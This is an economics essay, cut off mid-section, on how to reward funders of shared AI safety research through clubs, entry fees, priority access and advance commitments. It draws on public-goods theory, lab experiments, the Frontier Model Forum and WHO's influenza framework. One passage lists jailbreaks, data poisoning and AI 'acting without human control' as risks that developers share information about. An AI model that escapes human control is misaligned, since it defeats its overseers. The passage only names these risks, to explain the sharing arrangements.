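# Rewarding the funders of shared AI safety research: priority access, profit shares and advance commitments

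## Why shared safety research is underfunded

AI safety research is work on preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. It covers ways of training a model to do what its developer intends, tools for examining how a model works internally, and tests for dangerous abilities. The companies that build AI pay for part of it, and governments, universities and charities pay for more. Much of the research is useful to every developer. If one company pays for a test that reliably catches models lying to their users and publishes it, its competitors can use the test for free. Sharing the test makes everybody safer, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

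A *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop anyone from using. A published method for training models to be more honest is an example, because any number of labs can apply it and its funders cannot stop them once the paper is online. A good is *excludable* if whoever controls it can withhold it from those who do not pay, as a developer can with an unreleased AI model. A *club good* is excludable, but many can use it at once. One example is a library of test results that only subscribers can open. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples outside AI. *Free-riding* means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it, as a developer does if it contributes nothing to a joint testing project and then uses the published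 test.

### How much research would be enough

The economist Paul Samuelson gave public goods their modern mathematical form in two articles, published in 1954 and 1955. The amounts of bread that people eat add up to the total, whereas each person's consumption of a public good equals the total. If the amount that exists is X, one person consumes X₁ = X and another consumes X₂ = X. Samuelson's examples, reproduced in KEI's collection of definitions, *Social Goods*, were an outdoor circus and national defence.

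A rule for spending follows from that. An extra unit of a public good reaches everybody, so its worth is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should keep spending until that sum has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is a person's marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to them) and MC is the marginal cost. A self-interested funder counts only their own MB, so they stop much sooner, when that alone equals MC.

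In *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture for economics students, Bergstrom (2002) gives a simple example of how far short funding for a public good can fall. Two people have 3 units of wealth between them. Each cares about their own private consumption plus the square root of Y, the amount of a public good that costs one unit of wealth per unit. Their combined benefit from the public good is 2√Y, so the combined marginal benefit is 1/√Y, which equals the cost of 1 when Y = 1. If one selfish person controls all the wealth, that person counts only their own benefit, √Y. Their marginal benefit is 1/(2√Y), so they stop at Y = 1/4, a quarter of the amount that would be best for the group.

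The gap widens quickly with numbers. Put five such people in the example, with enough wealth to go round, and the right amount rises to 6.25 units, while each of them still sees no reason to push the total past a quarter of a unit. (Bergstrom also points out that in general the right amount depends on how wealth is divided, because people's willingness to pay for public goods changes with what they have. The square-root example avoids this, and so, more or less, do companies that count everything in dollars.)

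### Five developers and a dollar

Suppose there are five AI developers, and each dollar spent on shared safety research brings each of them 30 cents of benefit. The total benefit is $1.50, so by Samuelson's rule somebody should spend the dollar. But a developer that spends it alone gets 30 cents back and loses 70 cents, so no developer spends it.

Suppose five developers split the cost of $1 of safety research that is worth 30 cents to each of them. Each pays 20 cents and receives 30 cents of benefit. But a developer that quietly keeps its 20 cents loses only 6 cents of benefit, which is 30% of the research its share would have funded. This is true however much the others pay.

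However, research projects are often all-or-nothing, which changes the analysis slightly. For example, a project might cost $10 million, be worth $3 million to each developer, and be useless if only half finished.

| Developers paying | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | – |
| 4 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $3.0 million |
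| 3 | $3.3 million | −$0.3 million | $3.0 million if it went ahead |

The project would go ahead with four of the five developers, but not with three. So once one has dropped out, none of the other four can leave without ending the project. Every developer would like to be the one that drops out first, but if they all hold out, the project fails even though all five wanted it.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson sorts groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough that it would pay the full cost alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others are paying. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody, so nobody contributes. Five developers at 30 cents each are an intermediate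 group, which Olson says may or may not get its public good and will certainly need some coordination to do so.

If one developer were so large that each dollar it spent on research brought it $1.05 in benefits, it would fund the research itself, making the group what Olson calls "privileged." The small developers would benefit without paying, a pattern Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Even then, the large developer would usually fund less research than would be best for the group.

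Olson thinks small groups do better than large ones, but some of the evidence is about committees. In one bank, for example, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. It would be a stretch to infer from this that five competing companies will agree on a research budget. The evidence about large groups is stronger. Olson observes that no major modern state has supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious usefulness of courts and police. The thousands of businesses that use AI also gain from safer models, and they look much more like taxpayers than like a committee.

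### Private rewards for public work

Olson's remedy is the *selective incentive*, a benefit that goes only to those who contribute (or a punishment that falls only on those who do not). Under Olson's definition, the incentive must be large enough that a member is better off paying its share and collecting the reward than doing neither.

In the five-developer example, a company that spends a dollar gets 30 cents of benefit from the research, so the reward must be worth more than 70 cents to it. Paying that in cash would use up most of the research budget, unless the research earns money. Giving the company a finished tool six months before its competitors costs almost nothing, though the competitors lose six months of use.

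Sometimes the private benefit arises from the work itself and nobody has to add it. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, analyse activities with *joint products*, meaning that one activity yields both a private and a public benefit. Charitable giving is one of their cases and a military alliance is another. (They prefer "easy riding" to free-riding, because most contributors give something, only less than they should.) In their model, one unit of the activity costs p and produces β units of a benefit that only the buyer enjoys, along with γ units of a benefit that everyone enjoys. The buyer keeps buying until

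p = β × (value to the buyer of a unit of the private benefit) + γ × (value to the buyer of a unit of the public benefit)

For the developers, p is one dollar and the last term is 30 cents. If funding the research also gives a developer a private benefit worth 75 cents, such as having the first team to know the new method, the right-hand side comes to $1.05 and the developer spends the dollar without persuasion.

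Cornes and Sandler prove that contributors can give more when others give more, whereas the usual expectation is that they give less because the job is getting done anyway. This can happen when the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Early use of a testing tool plausibly works this way, since a head start is worth more when the shared research behind the tool is better. A fixed cash bonus would not gain value in this way. The result requires either strong complementarity or a strong tendency to want more of these benefits as one gets richer, and Cornes and Sandler say that theory cannot settle whether either holds in a given case. They also find that one of two contributors with identical tastes and incomes can end up paying most of the cost, so there is no reason to expect even equally matched developers to share costs equally.

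### What a funder can withhold

A reward for contributors works only if non-contributors go without it, so it matters which products of safety research anyone can withhold. The table lists these products from the hardest to withhold to the easiest.

| Product of the research | Can its owner keep it from non-funders? |
|---|---|
| Lower risk of an accident | No |
| Published findings | Not after publication |
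| Datasets | Partly, until someone copies them or collects similar data |
| Held-out test sets (questions that the owner hides from developers so that they cannot train on them) | Yes, until the questions leak |
| Models | Yes, if they run on the owner's machines; no, once the public can download them |
| Hosted testing services | Yes, and the owner can close an account at any time |

Most people care about the benefit in the first row, but nobody can sell it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares AI with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American industry. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to come out in court, other nuclear operators pressed the two sides to settle because the publicity was hurting all of them.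 An AI developer that lowers its own chance of a disaster similarly protects its competitors but cannot charge them for it. One careless company can also undo the safety that the others have paid for. Economists call something a *weakest-link good* when its level for everyone depends on whoever contributes least.

Findings are nearly as hard for a company to keep to itself. It can delay a paper or patent a technique, but Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to spread through the field eventually, because researchers tend to post their papers and code for free.

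Datasets are an awkward middle case. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a public trust gather the internet text and human feedback used to train AI models, and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Most of the proposal's difficulties arise because the material is easy to get elsewhere. Developers can scrape the internet themselves, so the trust would need ways to check which data a model was trained on, incentives for developers to sign up, and possibly regulation. Text written by other models might also replace much of what the trust held. The paper covers training data in general, but a safety dataset that a rival could rebuild in a few weeks would have the same problem. Olson counts a good as public even when exclusion is possible, as long as excluding people is more trouble than it is worth.

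Held-out test sets are unusual because their usefulness depends partly on secrecy. Once developers can train on the questions, a high score no longer means much. Even a developer that helped pay for the test should not see the questions, so its money buys the right to have its models scored or to see other models' scores.

The same product can also be a public good for one group and excludable for another. In Olson's example, people living in tall buildings along a parade route can watch for free, while everyone else has to buy a ticket. A testing service that serves only its funders would be a club good among developers, but preventing an accident would be a public good for everyone.

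### Whether AI safety fits the theory

Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety as a whole as a public good. They argue that everyone benefits from safety but whoever does the work bears the costs, so companies and countries are tempted to rely on each other's efforts. They consider the core good, AI systems that are safe and under control, to be public, but the tools for achieving it may not be. Some of what goes into those tools, such as computing power and skilled people, is excludable, and one group's use leaves less for others.

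They also find several places where the label fits badly. Only a few companies and governments are in a position to make the most advanced AI safe, and describing safety as a task for all humanity may make them seem less responsible for it. The label could also make free-riding worse, because a company that expects to have to give away its discoveries has less reason to fund the research. This second problem seems similar to the way the risk of expropriation discourages investment, and it is the main argument for letting funders keep something for themselves.

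A third strain, which they call the "safety-capability paradox", is that much safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it can strengthen a rival. They consider testing protocols, monitoring tools, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms fairly separate from capability, but not alignment research (getting a model to pursue the intended goals) or work on reliability.

This entanglement partly helps funding, because research that also improves the product is a joint product in Cornes and Sandler's sense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, is probably an example. Trout cites it as safety work that makes small improvements to an established technique, and notes that developers have refined it extensively. A plausible reason is that it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use as well as safer. If that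 is right, the shortage should be worst in work that does little for sales, such as the testing and monitoring on Blomquist and colleagues' list of separable tasks. Trout would add exploratory research into new ways of building safe systems, where the costs come early and competitors gain much of the benefit.

Nobody in this literature has measured how large the shortage is. Blomquist and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis with no spending figures. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be prioritised more or much more. The survey predates the current generation of models, and researchers tend to favour more research. The theoretical case for *some* underfunding is still strong, because it requires only that some companies benefit from research they did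 not pay for.

Four rewards might attract more money. Funders can form a club and share results among its members. They can receive priority access, which lets them use a tool, result or model before others can, or exclusive access, which others never get. They can take a profit share, a claim on the money the research earns. Or a group of buyers can offer an advance market commitment, a binding promise to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet if it meets a stated standard. Whoever finances the work then knows there will be a customer. Access costs little to grant, but it can be offered only for products that an owner can withhold, and it makes others wait or do without. Profit shares let anyone who pays use the research, but they are worth having only if the research sells.

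## Membership clubs that charge for entry

A swimming club splits the cost of a pool among its members and keeps everyone else out. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share such a good. Samuelson's theory dealt only with the extremes. A private good, such as a pair of shoes, is best shared by no more than one person or one family. A pure public good has no upper limit, because a newcomer takes nothing from anyone else and might help pay for it. Most shared goods lie in between, and for these Buchanan wanted to find the "membership margin", the point at which a club should stop growing.

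### When another member costs more than it brings

In the simplest version of the theory, everyone is identical and the members split the cost equally. A new member lowers everyone's dues but also makes the pool more crowded. If the pool costs C and the club has s members, each pays C/s, and one more member saves each of them roughly C/s². The club should keep admitting people until

C/s² = what each member loses from the crowding that one more member causes

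Suppose AI developers share a testing laboratory that costs $10 million a year, and that queues for the machines cost each developer $0.4 million a year times the number of members.

| Members | Dues per member | Cost of queues per member | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.33 million | $1.20 million | $4.53 million |
| 4 | $2.50 million | $1.60 million | $4.10 million |
| 5 | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $4.00 million |
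| 6 | $1.67 million | $2.40 million | $4.07 million |
| 7 | $1.43 million | $2.80 million | $4.23 million |

The best size is five members, because a sixth would save each of them $0.33 million in dues but cost each of them $0.4 million in delays. A developer gains from joining if the laboratory is worth more than $4 million a year to it. Buying more machines would shorten the queues and let the club take more members, so the club has to choose its size and its equipment together.

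Buchanan observes that people with high incomes tend to own swimming pools while everyone else shares them. The largest AI developers could likewise choose to build their own laboratories rather than wait for a turn in somebody else's.

Two drawbacks of adding members would limit the size of a club for sharing safety information, such as a list of known weaknesses in AI models. Each extra reader is one more place from which the list could leak, and in this industry each reader is also a competitor, who gets a little stronger by reading it. Information doesn't get crowded the way a pool does, so if these drawbacks are small, the best club is very large.

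Buchanan warns that the theory covers only people who join a club for economic reasons, not those who join for companionship. It would also not cover a developer that joins a safety club mainly to look responsible.

### Why large groups fail to pay voluntarily

The members in Buchanan's model are identical, so each knows what the pool is worth to the others. Real companies know much less about each other, and any of them can claim to have little money or little interest in the pool when asked to pay.

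Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a group deciding whether to undertake a project. Every member must agree, and only each member knows what the project is worth to them. They proved that if these private values are independent, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worth more to the group than it costs.

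In a large group, what one person says a project is worth to them hardly affects whether it goes ahead. Someone who values it highly can therefore claim to value it very little, pay very little, and almost certainly enjoy it anyway. The group can prevent this only by charging no one much more than it would charge the person who values the project least. If that person would pay nothing, the group raises almost nothing.

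Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, a draft of a 2004 journal article, gives formulas that show how quickly this happens. Suppose each user's value for a project, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the project costs 0.16 per user. The average value is 0.5, so the project is worth about three times its cost. On average, the group can collect only 2v − 1 from a user with value v, because it has to leave the rest as a reward for not understating v. (This is negative for users with v below a half, because they must not lose from the project either, and charging others more makes understatement more tempting.) To cover the cost, 2v − 1 must average at least 0.16 over the cases when the project goes ahead, so v must average at least 0.58 in those cases. Two people's values will quite often average that much, but a hundred people's almost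 never will, because the average of a hundred random values stays close to 0.5.

| Users | Chance that the project is worth its cost | Best achievable chance of funding it without exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 78% |
| 5 | more than 99% | 62% |
| 20 | almost 100% | about 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | less than 1% |

Under these assumptions, no voluntary arrangement can do better than the right-hand column. For five developers, that limit is bad but not hopeless, much as Olson expected of intermediate groups.

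The theorem is a weaker guide to AI research in two other respects. It assumes that the total cost rises with the number of users, but inventing a training method costs the same whether five companies use it or five hundred. Norman notes that if the cost stays the same while the group grows, a tiny charge per head can be enough. The assumption fits a testing service better, because the service has to run every customer's models. The theorem also assumes that how much one user values the project is independent of how much others do. Developers face many of the same regulators and the same risk of a public backlash, so a tool that is valuable to one is probably valuable to the others. When values are correlated, a group can sometimes find out what they are and fund the project without excluding anybody.

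### A fee at the door

If the group can exclude people, they have less reason to understate how much they value the project, because anyone who claims not to care about it can't use it. Norman shows that in a large group a very simple rule then does almost as well as any possible arrangement. The organiser announces a fee, goes ahead if enough people agree to pay it, and admits only those who do. Nobody gains by lying, because each person decides only whether the project is worth the fee.

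In the example, a fee of p attracts everyone whose value is above p, which is a share 1 − p of the group. It therefore raises p(1 − p) per head, and to cover the cost this must equal 0.16:

p(1 − p) = 0.16, so p = 0.2

(A fee of 0.8 would raise the same amount from far fewer people.) At 0.2, four-fifths of the group pay and a fifth stay outside. Those left out value the project least, at 0.1 on average, so the group loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per head out of a total value of 0.5, or 4%. This loss is small given that a large group would otherwise almost never fund the project, but it is still a waste because letting the remaining fifth in would cost nothing. Norman's fee comes close to the best that a voluntary scheme can do, which is still less than an all-knowing planner could achieve.

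With five developers the advantage is smaller. The organiser could ask each for 0.27 and go ahead if at least three sign up, which would cover the total cost of 0.8. The project would then go ahead 87% of the time, compared with 62% for the best scheme without exclusion. Counting any money left over, the group would get 87% of the net benefit it could have had with perfect information, compared with 77% without exclusion. The theory therefore favours a club for five companies, but exclusion rescues an otherwise doomed project only in much larger groups, such as the thousands of businesses that use AI.

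There is also a limit to how much an entry fee can raise. In the example, revenue per head is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. A project that costs 0.3 per head and is worth 0.5 ought to go ahead, but no entry fee will pay for it. Expensive research whose value varies widely between users could easily be in this position.

A company running the same project for profit would charge 0.5, the fee that brings in the most money, and exclude half the users. The group would lose a quarter of the total value instead of 4%. Norman finds that a profit-seeking owner generally excludes too many people and, where it can choose how much to provide, usually provides too little. On this reasoning, a club that only needs to cover its costs is a better owner for a testing service than a business with no competitors.

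Clubs can raise more from fees by selling several goods together. Fang and Norman (2008), in *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, show that bundling can fund goods whose separate fees would not cover their costs, and that it excludes fewer users. Suppose two projects each cost 0.26 per head, and each user's values for the two are unrelated. Separate fees would fail because neither can raise more than 0.25, but a single fee for both can raise up to 0.54, enough to cover the combined cost of 0.52. People who care little about one project often care more about the other, so their values for the pair differ less, which makes it easier to set a fee that most will pay. A safety club therefore has good reason to offer its members threat warnings, test sets and workshops for one subscription.

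### Exclusion in the laboratory

Economists have tested exclusion in experiments with volunteers, usually students playing for small sums. In the standard game, each player receives some money, keeps as much as they like and puts the rest into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone puts in everything, but each player earns the most by putting in nothing.

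Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, ran a version with 272 economics students in teams of four at the University of Valencia. The teams played ten rounds, then a surprise ten more. Each unit a player contributed paid half a unit to every team member, including that player. In some teams, whoever gave least in a round received nothing from the pot, unless all four had given the same. In others, the remaining players also divided up the excluded player's share. The researchers also varied whether a team's output depended on its members' average, highest or lowest contribution.

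| Output depends on | Average contribution with no exclusion | With exclusion | With exclusion, lost share going to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average contribution | 31% of the money | 88% | 97% |
| The highest contribution | 35% | 99% | 94% |
| The lowest contribution | 22% | 44% | 77% |

When payoffs depended on the average contribution, exclusion nearly tripled contributions and reversed their usual decline. Teams without exclusion were giving 10% by the last round, while teams with it had risen from 70% at the start to 97%. Exclusion raised earnings less, from 65% of the maximum to 83%, because the money that excluded players would have received was lost.

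Only the bottom row resembles a weakest-link good. Contributions doubled on average, but with so few teams the difference was not statistically significant, and earnings stayed at 52% of the maximum. Throwing out the weakest member didn't help the others much, because that member's contribution still determined what they got. Some generous players gave up quickly. Dividing the lost share among the others did help, but it is hard to see how a safety club could copy this, because a company that loses its login to a testing tool leaves no spare portion of the tool to divide.

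High contributions can also be wasteful. If only the highest contribution counts, one generous player is enough and the other three waste their money. Exclusion led nearly everybody to give everything, but earnings rose only from 81% to 86% of the maximum. A club that rewarded its members for spending on safety could create similar waste if they all built the same test.

The players in this experiment competed to avoid last place rather than paying a fixed fee. *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods* (Swope, 2002) tested something closer to an entry fee, a minimum contribution below which a player got nothing from the public good. Contributions rose in most cases, but players didn't always end up better off, because excluding someone from a good they could have used for free is a loss to the group. Where players failed to coordinate, exclusion reduced both contributions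 and welfare. The outcome depended on how high the minimum was and how much the public good paid compared with keeping the money.

The fee can be small. In *Does a membership fee foster successful public good provision?*, Bchir and Willinger (2013) studied groups funding a project that goes ahead only if they raise enough, like the $10 million project that fails if too few developers pay. In one version everybody benefited from a successful project, and in the other only those who had paid a small membership fee did. They describe the fee's effect as "surprisingly strong". With the fee, groups funded the project more often, and cooperation took longer to break down.

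Partial exclusion can also encourage contributions. In a 2017 experiment by Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servatka, the players who gave most got the best access to the public good, and those who gave least got restricted access. The median player contributed everything, round after round. When the researchers assigned the same ranks at random, contributions were lower and declined over time, so people were responding to the chance to earn better access. This suggests that a safety research club could offer small contributors slower or more limited access and still give them a reason to contribute more.

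A club can fall short of funding even if it excludes everyone who doesn't pay. Cox, in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, studied an excludable project whose value was uncertain but the same for everybody, with each player holding some private information about it. Contributions still fell short. The players seem to have overlooked that if enough others were willing to pay, those others probably had good news about the project. A developer might make the same mistake with an unproven testing method, declining to join because its own team has doubts, without considering that the project will go ahead only if several other teams are convinced.

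The size of these effects is not a reliable forecast for AI companies. The students in Valencia earned €16 on average for less than an hour's work, saw exactly what everyone on their team had given, and had nothing to fear from each other outside the room. The direction of the effect seems likely to carry over, as does its weakening when the least careful participant determines the result.

### The Frontier Model Forum

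The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to such a club in AI safety. Members pay fees to fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. It works on best practice, safety science and information-sharing, focusing on severe risks such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

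The Frontier Model Forum requires members to meet technical and safety criteria as well as contribute money. According to the September 2024 version of its *Membership* page, an applicant must provide evidence that it can develop the most advanced models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it beats every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer several months behind the leaders can still qualify. The applicant must also have publicly acknowledged that frontier models pose risks, published guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and set up internal reviews that can delay or stop a release. It must support safety research, including tests by outsiders, take part in the Forum's activities, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

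The three-year commitment makes sense as a defence against free-riding, since a company could otherwise join for a few months, learn what the others had found, and leave. It also protects the companies that stay from suddenly having to cover a larger share of the costs. The Forum doesn't list its fees on its website, so outsiders can't tell whether members pay equally, as in Buchanan's model, or whether the largest companies pay more.

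Norman's entry fee keeps out only those who value the club at less than the fee. The Forum's rules also keep out companies that would pay, if their models are too weak or their safety record is too limited. In Buchanan's terms, that would be sensible if the added risk of leaks from an extra member outweighed the money and knowledge it contributed. It makes less sense as a way of raising money for research, because the Forum forgoes a fee from every company it turns away.

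At first there was not much to exclude anyone from. Workshops and published reports are pleasant to have, but no company needs to join a club to read a report. (The AI Safety Fund that the Forum helped to set up pays for research that outsiders can use as well.) This changed in March 2025, when all the members signed an agreement to share sensitive information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

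- weaknesses in models, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and *data poisoning* (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from);
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model;
- worrying abilities, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

Only members could take part. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other member companies to be told about some findings that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. Early notice is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and publication also alerts attackers.

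By February 2026, members had exchanged information about weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test data for questions in biology and computer security that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer. That is plausible, but it is the Forum's own assessment, and the Forum gives no count of what members shared or example of a problem that sharing prevented.

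Because the agreement is voluntary, a member can free-ride by paying its fee, reading about everyone else's jailbreaks and reporting none of its own. The fee covers the cost of running the exchange, but the valuable part is the information, which companies contribute for free. A handful of companies that deal with each other constantly may keep contributing out of professional pride and the hope of getting something back. If they don't, the experiments on ranked access suggest giving the fullest access to the members that report the most. However, members could easily inflate a simple count of reports with trivial jailbreaks, and judging the quality of reports would take staff whom the competing members all trust.

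As of February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also wants to pass on tools that are too sensitive to publish. Companies that can get the warnings without joining have less reason to pay for membership, and each additional recipient adds a risk of leaks. But if outsiders report their own jailbreaks, that information may be worth more to the members than a fee, especially if each company finds different weaknesses. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on terms that the Forum had not announced in its February update, above all whether outsiders must contribute information in order to receive it.

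Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to start a separate organisation for safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they have modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that refuses to pay its dues can lose its business. A voluntary body for AI developers would have to make membership attractive enough to keep companies in.

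### Paying to use the influenza network

Drug companies have paid for some shared safety work without having to join a club first. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a worldwide network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses and work out which strains vaccines should target. Governments pay for most of the laboratories, and vaccine makers depend on their work. For decades the companies paid nothing for it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines it could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011.

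Under the framework, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network pay a yearly "partnership contribution". The total is meant to equal half of the network's running costs. Those costs were estimated at about $56.5 million for 2010, so the standing annual total was set at $28 million. Companies with larger sales of influenza products pay more. Most of the money helps poorer countries detect and prepare for outbreaks, and part is held back for use in a pandemic.

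In the worked example, a flat entry fee of 0.2 shut out a fifth of the users because everyone had to pay the same amount. A small manufacturer charged according to its sales has less reason to stay away, and the network benefits from having it as a user. Sales are only a rough guide to how much a company benefits from the network, but they are much harder to understate than its private opinion of what the network is worth. AI developers could split the cost of a testing service in the same way, by revenue or computing use.

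Contributions under the framework are not limited to money. A company that wants samples of a potential pandemic virus has to sign a contract with WHO, and a vaccine maker's contract can include a promise to donate at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine production or to reserve a share at affordable prices. WHO can insist on this because it can refuse to send the physical sample. It has much less leverage over a manufacturer that only reads the network's published advice on which strains to use, and the Forum has the same problem once a member has posted a jailbreak online.

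## Early access as the funder's reward

AI developers compete with each other, so a developer may care as much about having a testing tool before its rivals as about having it at all. Priority access could therefore bring in money that an ordinary membership fee would not. But this part of the reward shrinks as more rivals join, because they get early access too.

### What access is worth to one developer

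Suppose six developers could share a $12 million research project. If m of them fund it equally, each pays $12/m million. The project makes AI somewhat safer, which is worth s to every developer, whether it pays or not. Only the funders can use the resulting tool, and that access is worth A(m) to each of them when there are m funders.

A developer that expects the project to go ahead anyway has two options:

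join: s + A(m) − 12/m

stay out: s

The safety benefit s appears in both, so it drops out, and the developer joins if A(m) is at least 12/m. However large s is, it doesn't affect the decision. (The exception is a *pivotal* developer, whose payment decides whether the project happens at all. If it stays out it loses s as well, which gives it an extra reason to pay.)

The value of access has two parts:

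A(m) = u + a(6 − m)

Here u is the value of using the tool, a is the value of being ahead of one rival that lacks it, and 6 − m is the number of such rivals. How the total changes with membership depends on which part is larger.

One product might be a testing platform that saves developers a lot of work but wins them few customers, so u is 2.5 and a is 0.4. Another might be a technique for getting through big customers' safety checks quickly. It wins contracts from rivals that lack it but has little other benefit, so u is 0.4 and a is 1.2. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

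| Funders | Price for each | Value of access to the testing platform | Value of access to the contract-winning technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The testing platform can attract the whole industry. Once five companies fund it, a sixth would pay $2.0 million for access worth $2.5 million to it. The other five would be no worse off, because their dues would fall by as much as the lead they lose is worth. Getting started is harder, because with only three funders, each would lose $0.3 million. It therefore makes sense for each funder to promise to pay only if at least three others do.

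The contract-winning technique can attract exactly three funders, who would only break even. A fourth would pay $3.0 million for access worth $2.8 million, and the first three would then lose money too. If all six joined, none would be ahead of the others, and each would have paid $2.0 million for use worth $0.4 million.

Adding up what all the funders would pay shows why. The most a club of m can raise is

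m × u + a × m(6 − m)

The first term grows with every new member. The second rises with the number of funder-outsider pairs, which is 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0 as the club grows from one member to six. A club that relies on competitive advantage for its funding therefore raises the most money when half the industry is outside, much as the profit-seeking owner in Norman's example did best by excluding half the users.

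The formula includes the gain from being ahead but not the loss from being behind. Suppose a developer without the technique loses b for each rival that has it. The mth funder then also avoids a loss of b(m − 1) by joining, so access is worth u + a(6 − m) + b(m − 1). If the loss from being behind equals the gain from being ahead, a and b are both 1.2, and access is worth $6.4 million however many have joined. All six would then pay, purely to avoid being left out. Once they have all joined, none has an advantage, and each has paid $2.0 million for $0.4 million of use. They benefit overall only if the extra safety is worth more than $1.6 million to each of them. A race like this can fund a public good that nobody would have paid for directly, but it can also fund things that are not worth the money.

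### How long the lead lasts

The table assumes exclusive access. With priority access, outsiders get the tool later, so what a funder buys is only the lead time.

Suppose that the tool is worth half as much each year as it was the year before, partly because newer methods overtake it and partly because companies care less about distant benefits. Half of its total value then falls in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on. Suppose also that at the end of each year there is a chance ℓ that the tool leaks, which ends the lead early. The share of A(m) that a funder can expect from a lead of L years is

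share = ½ × (1 − q^L) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − ℓ)/2

For the testing platform with all six developers in the club, access has to be worth at least the $2.0 million that each pays.

| Lead time | Value of access with no leaks ($ million) | Value with a 20% chance of a leak each year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| 3 years | 2.19 | 1.95 |
| 4 years | 2.34 | 2.03 |
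| Permanent | 2.50 | 2.08 |

Counting in whole years, the lead has to last three years for the funder to break even if nothing leaks, and four if the yearly risk of a leak is 20%. If that risk is above 25%, no lead is long enough. The contract-winning technique only broke even with permanent exclusivity, so the funder would lose money on it with any limit on the lead or any risk of a leak. A six-month head start on the testing platform would be worth about $0.7 million, roughly a third of the price.

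Early access is a weaker reward when a tool stays useful for longer, because more of the tool's value comes after the lead has ended. If the platform lost only a fifth of its value each year, a one-year lead would capture a fifth of the total instead of half. Early access is therefore more attractive for things that go stale quickly, such as the warnings about new jailbreaks that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, than for a basic method that developers will still be using in ten years.

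A subsidy can make up for a short lead. If a government pays half the cost of the testing platform, each of the six developers pays $1.0 million, so a one-year lead worth $1.25 million is enough to justify contributing.

### SEMATECH's one-year head start

American chip makers tried almost exactly this combination. In August 1987, after losing much of the world market to Japanese companies, several of them founded SEMATECH, a research consortium for improving the machines and methods used to make chips. It soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, which together held about 80% of American chip-making capacity. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, so its members kept competing for customers.

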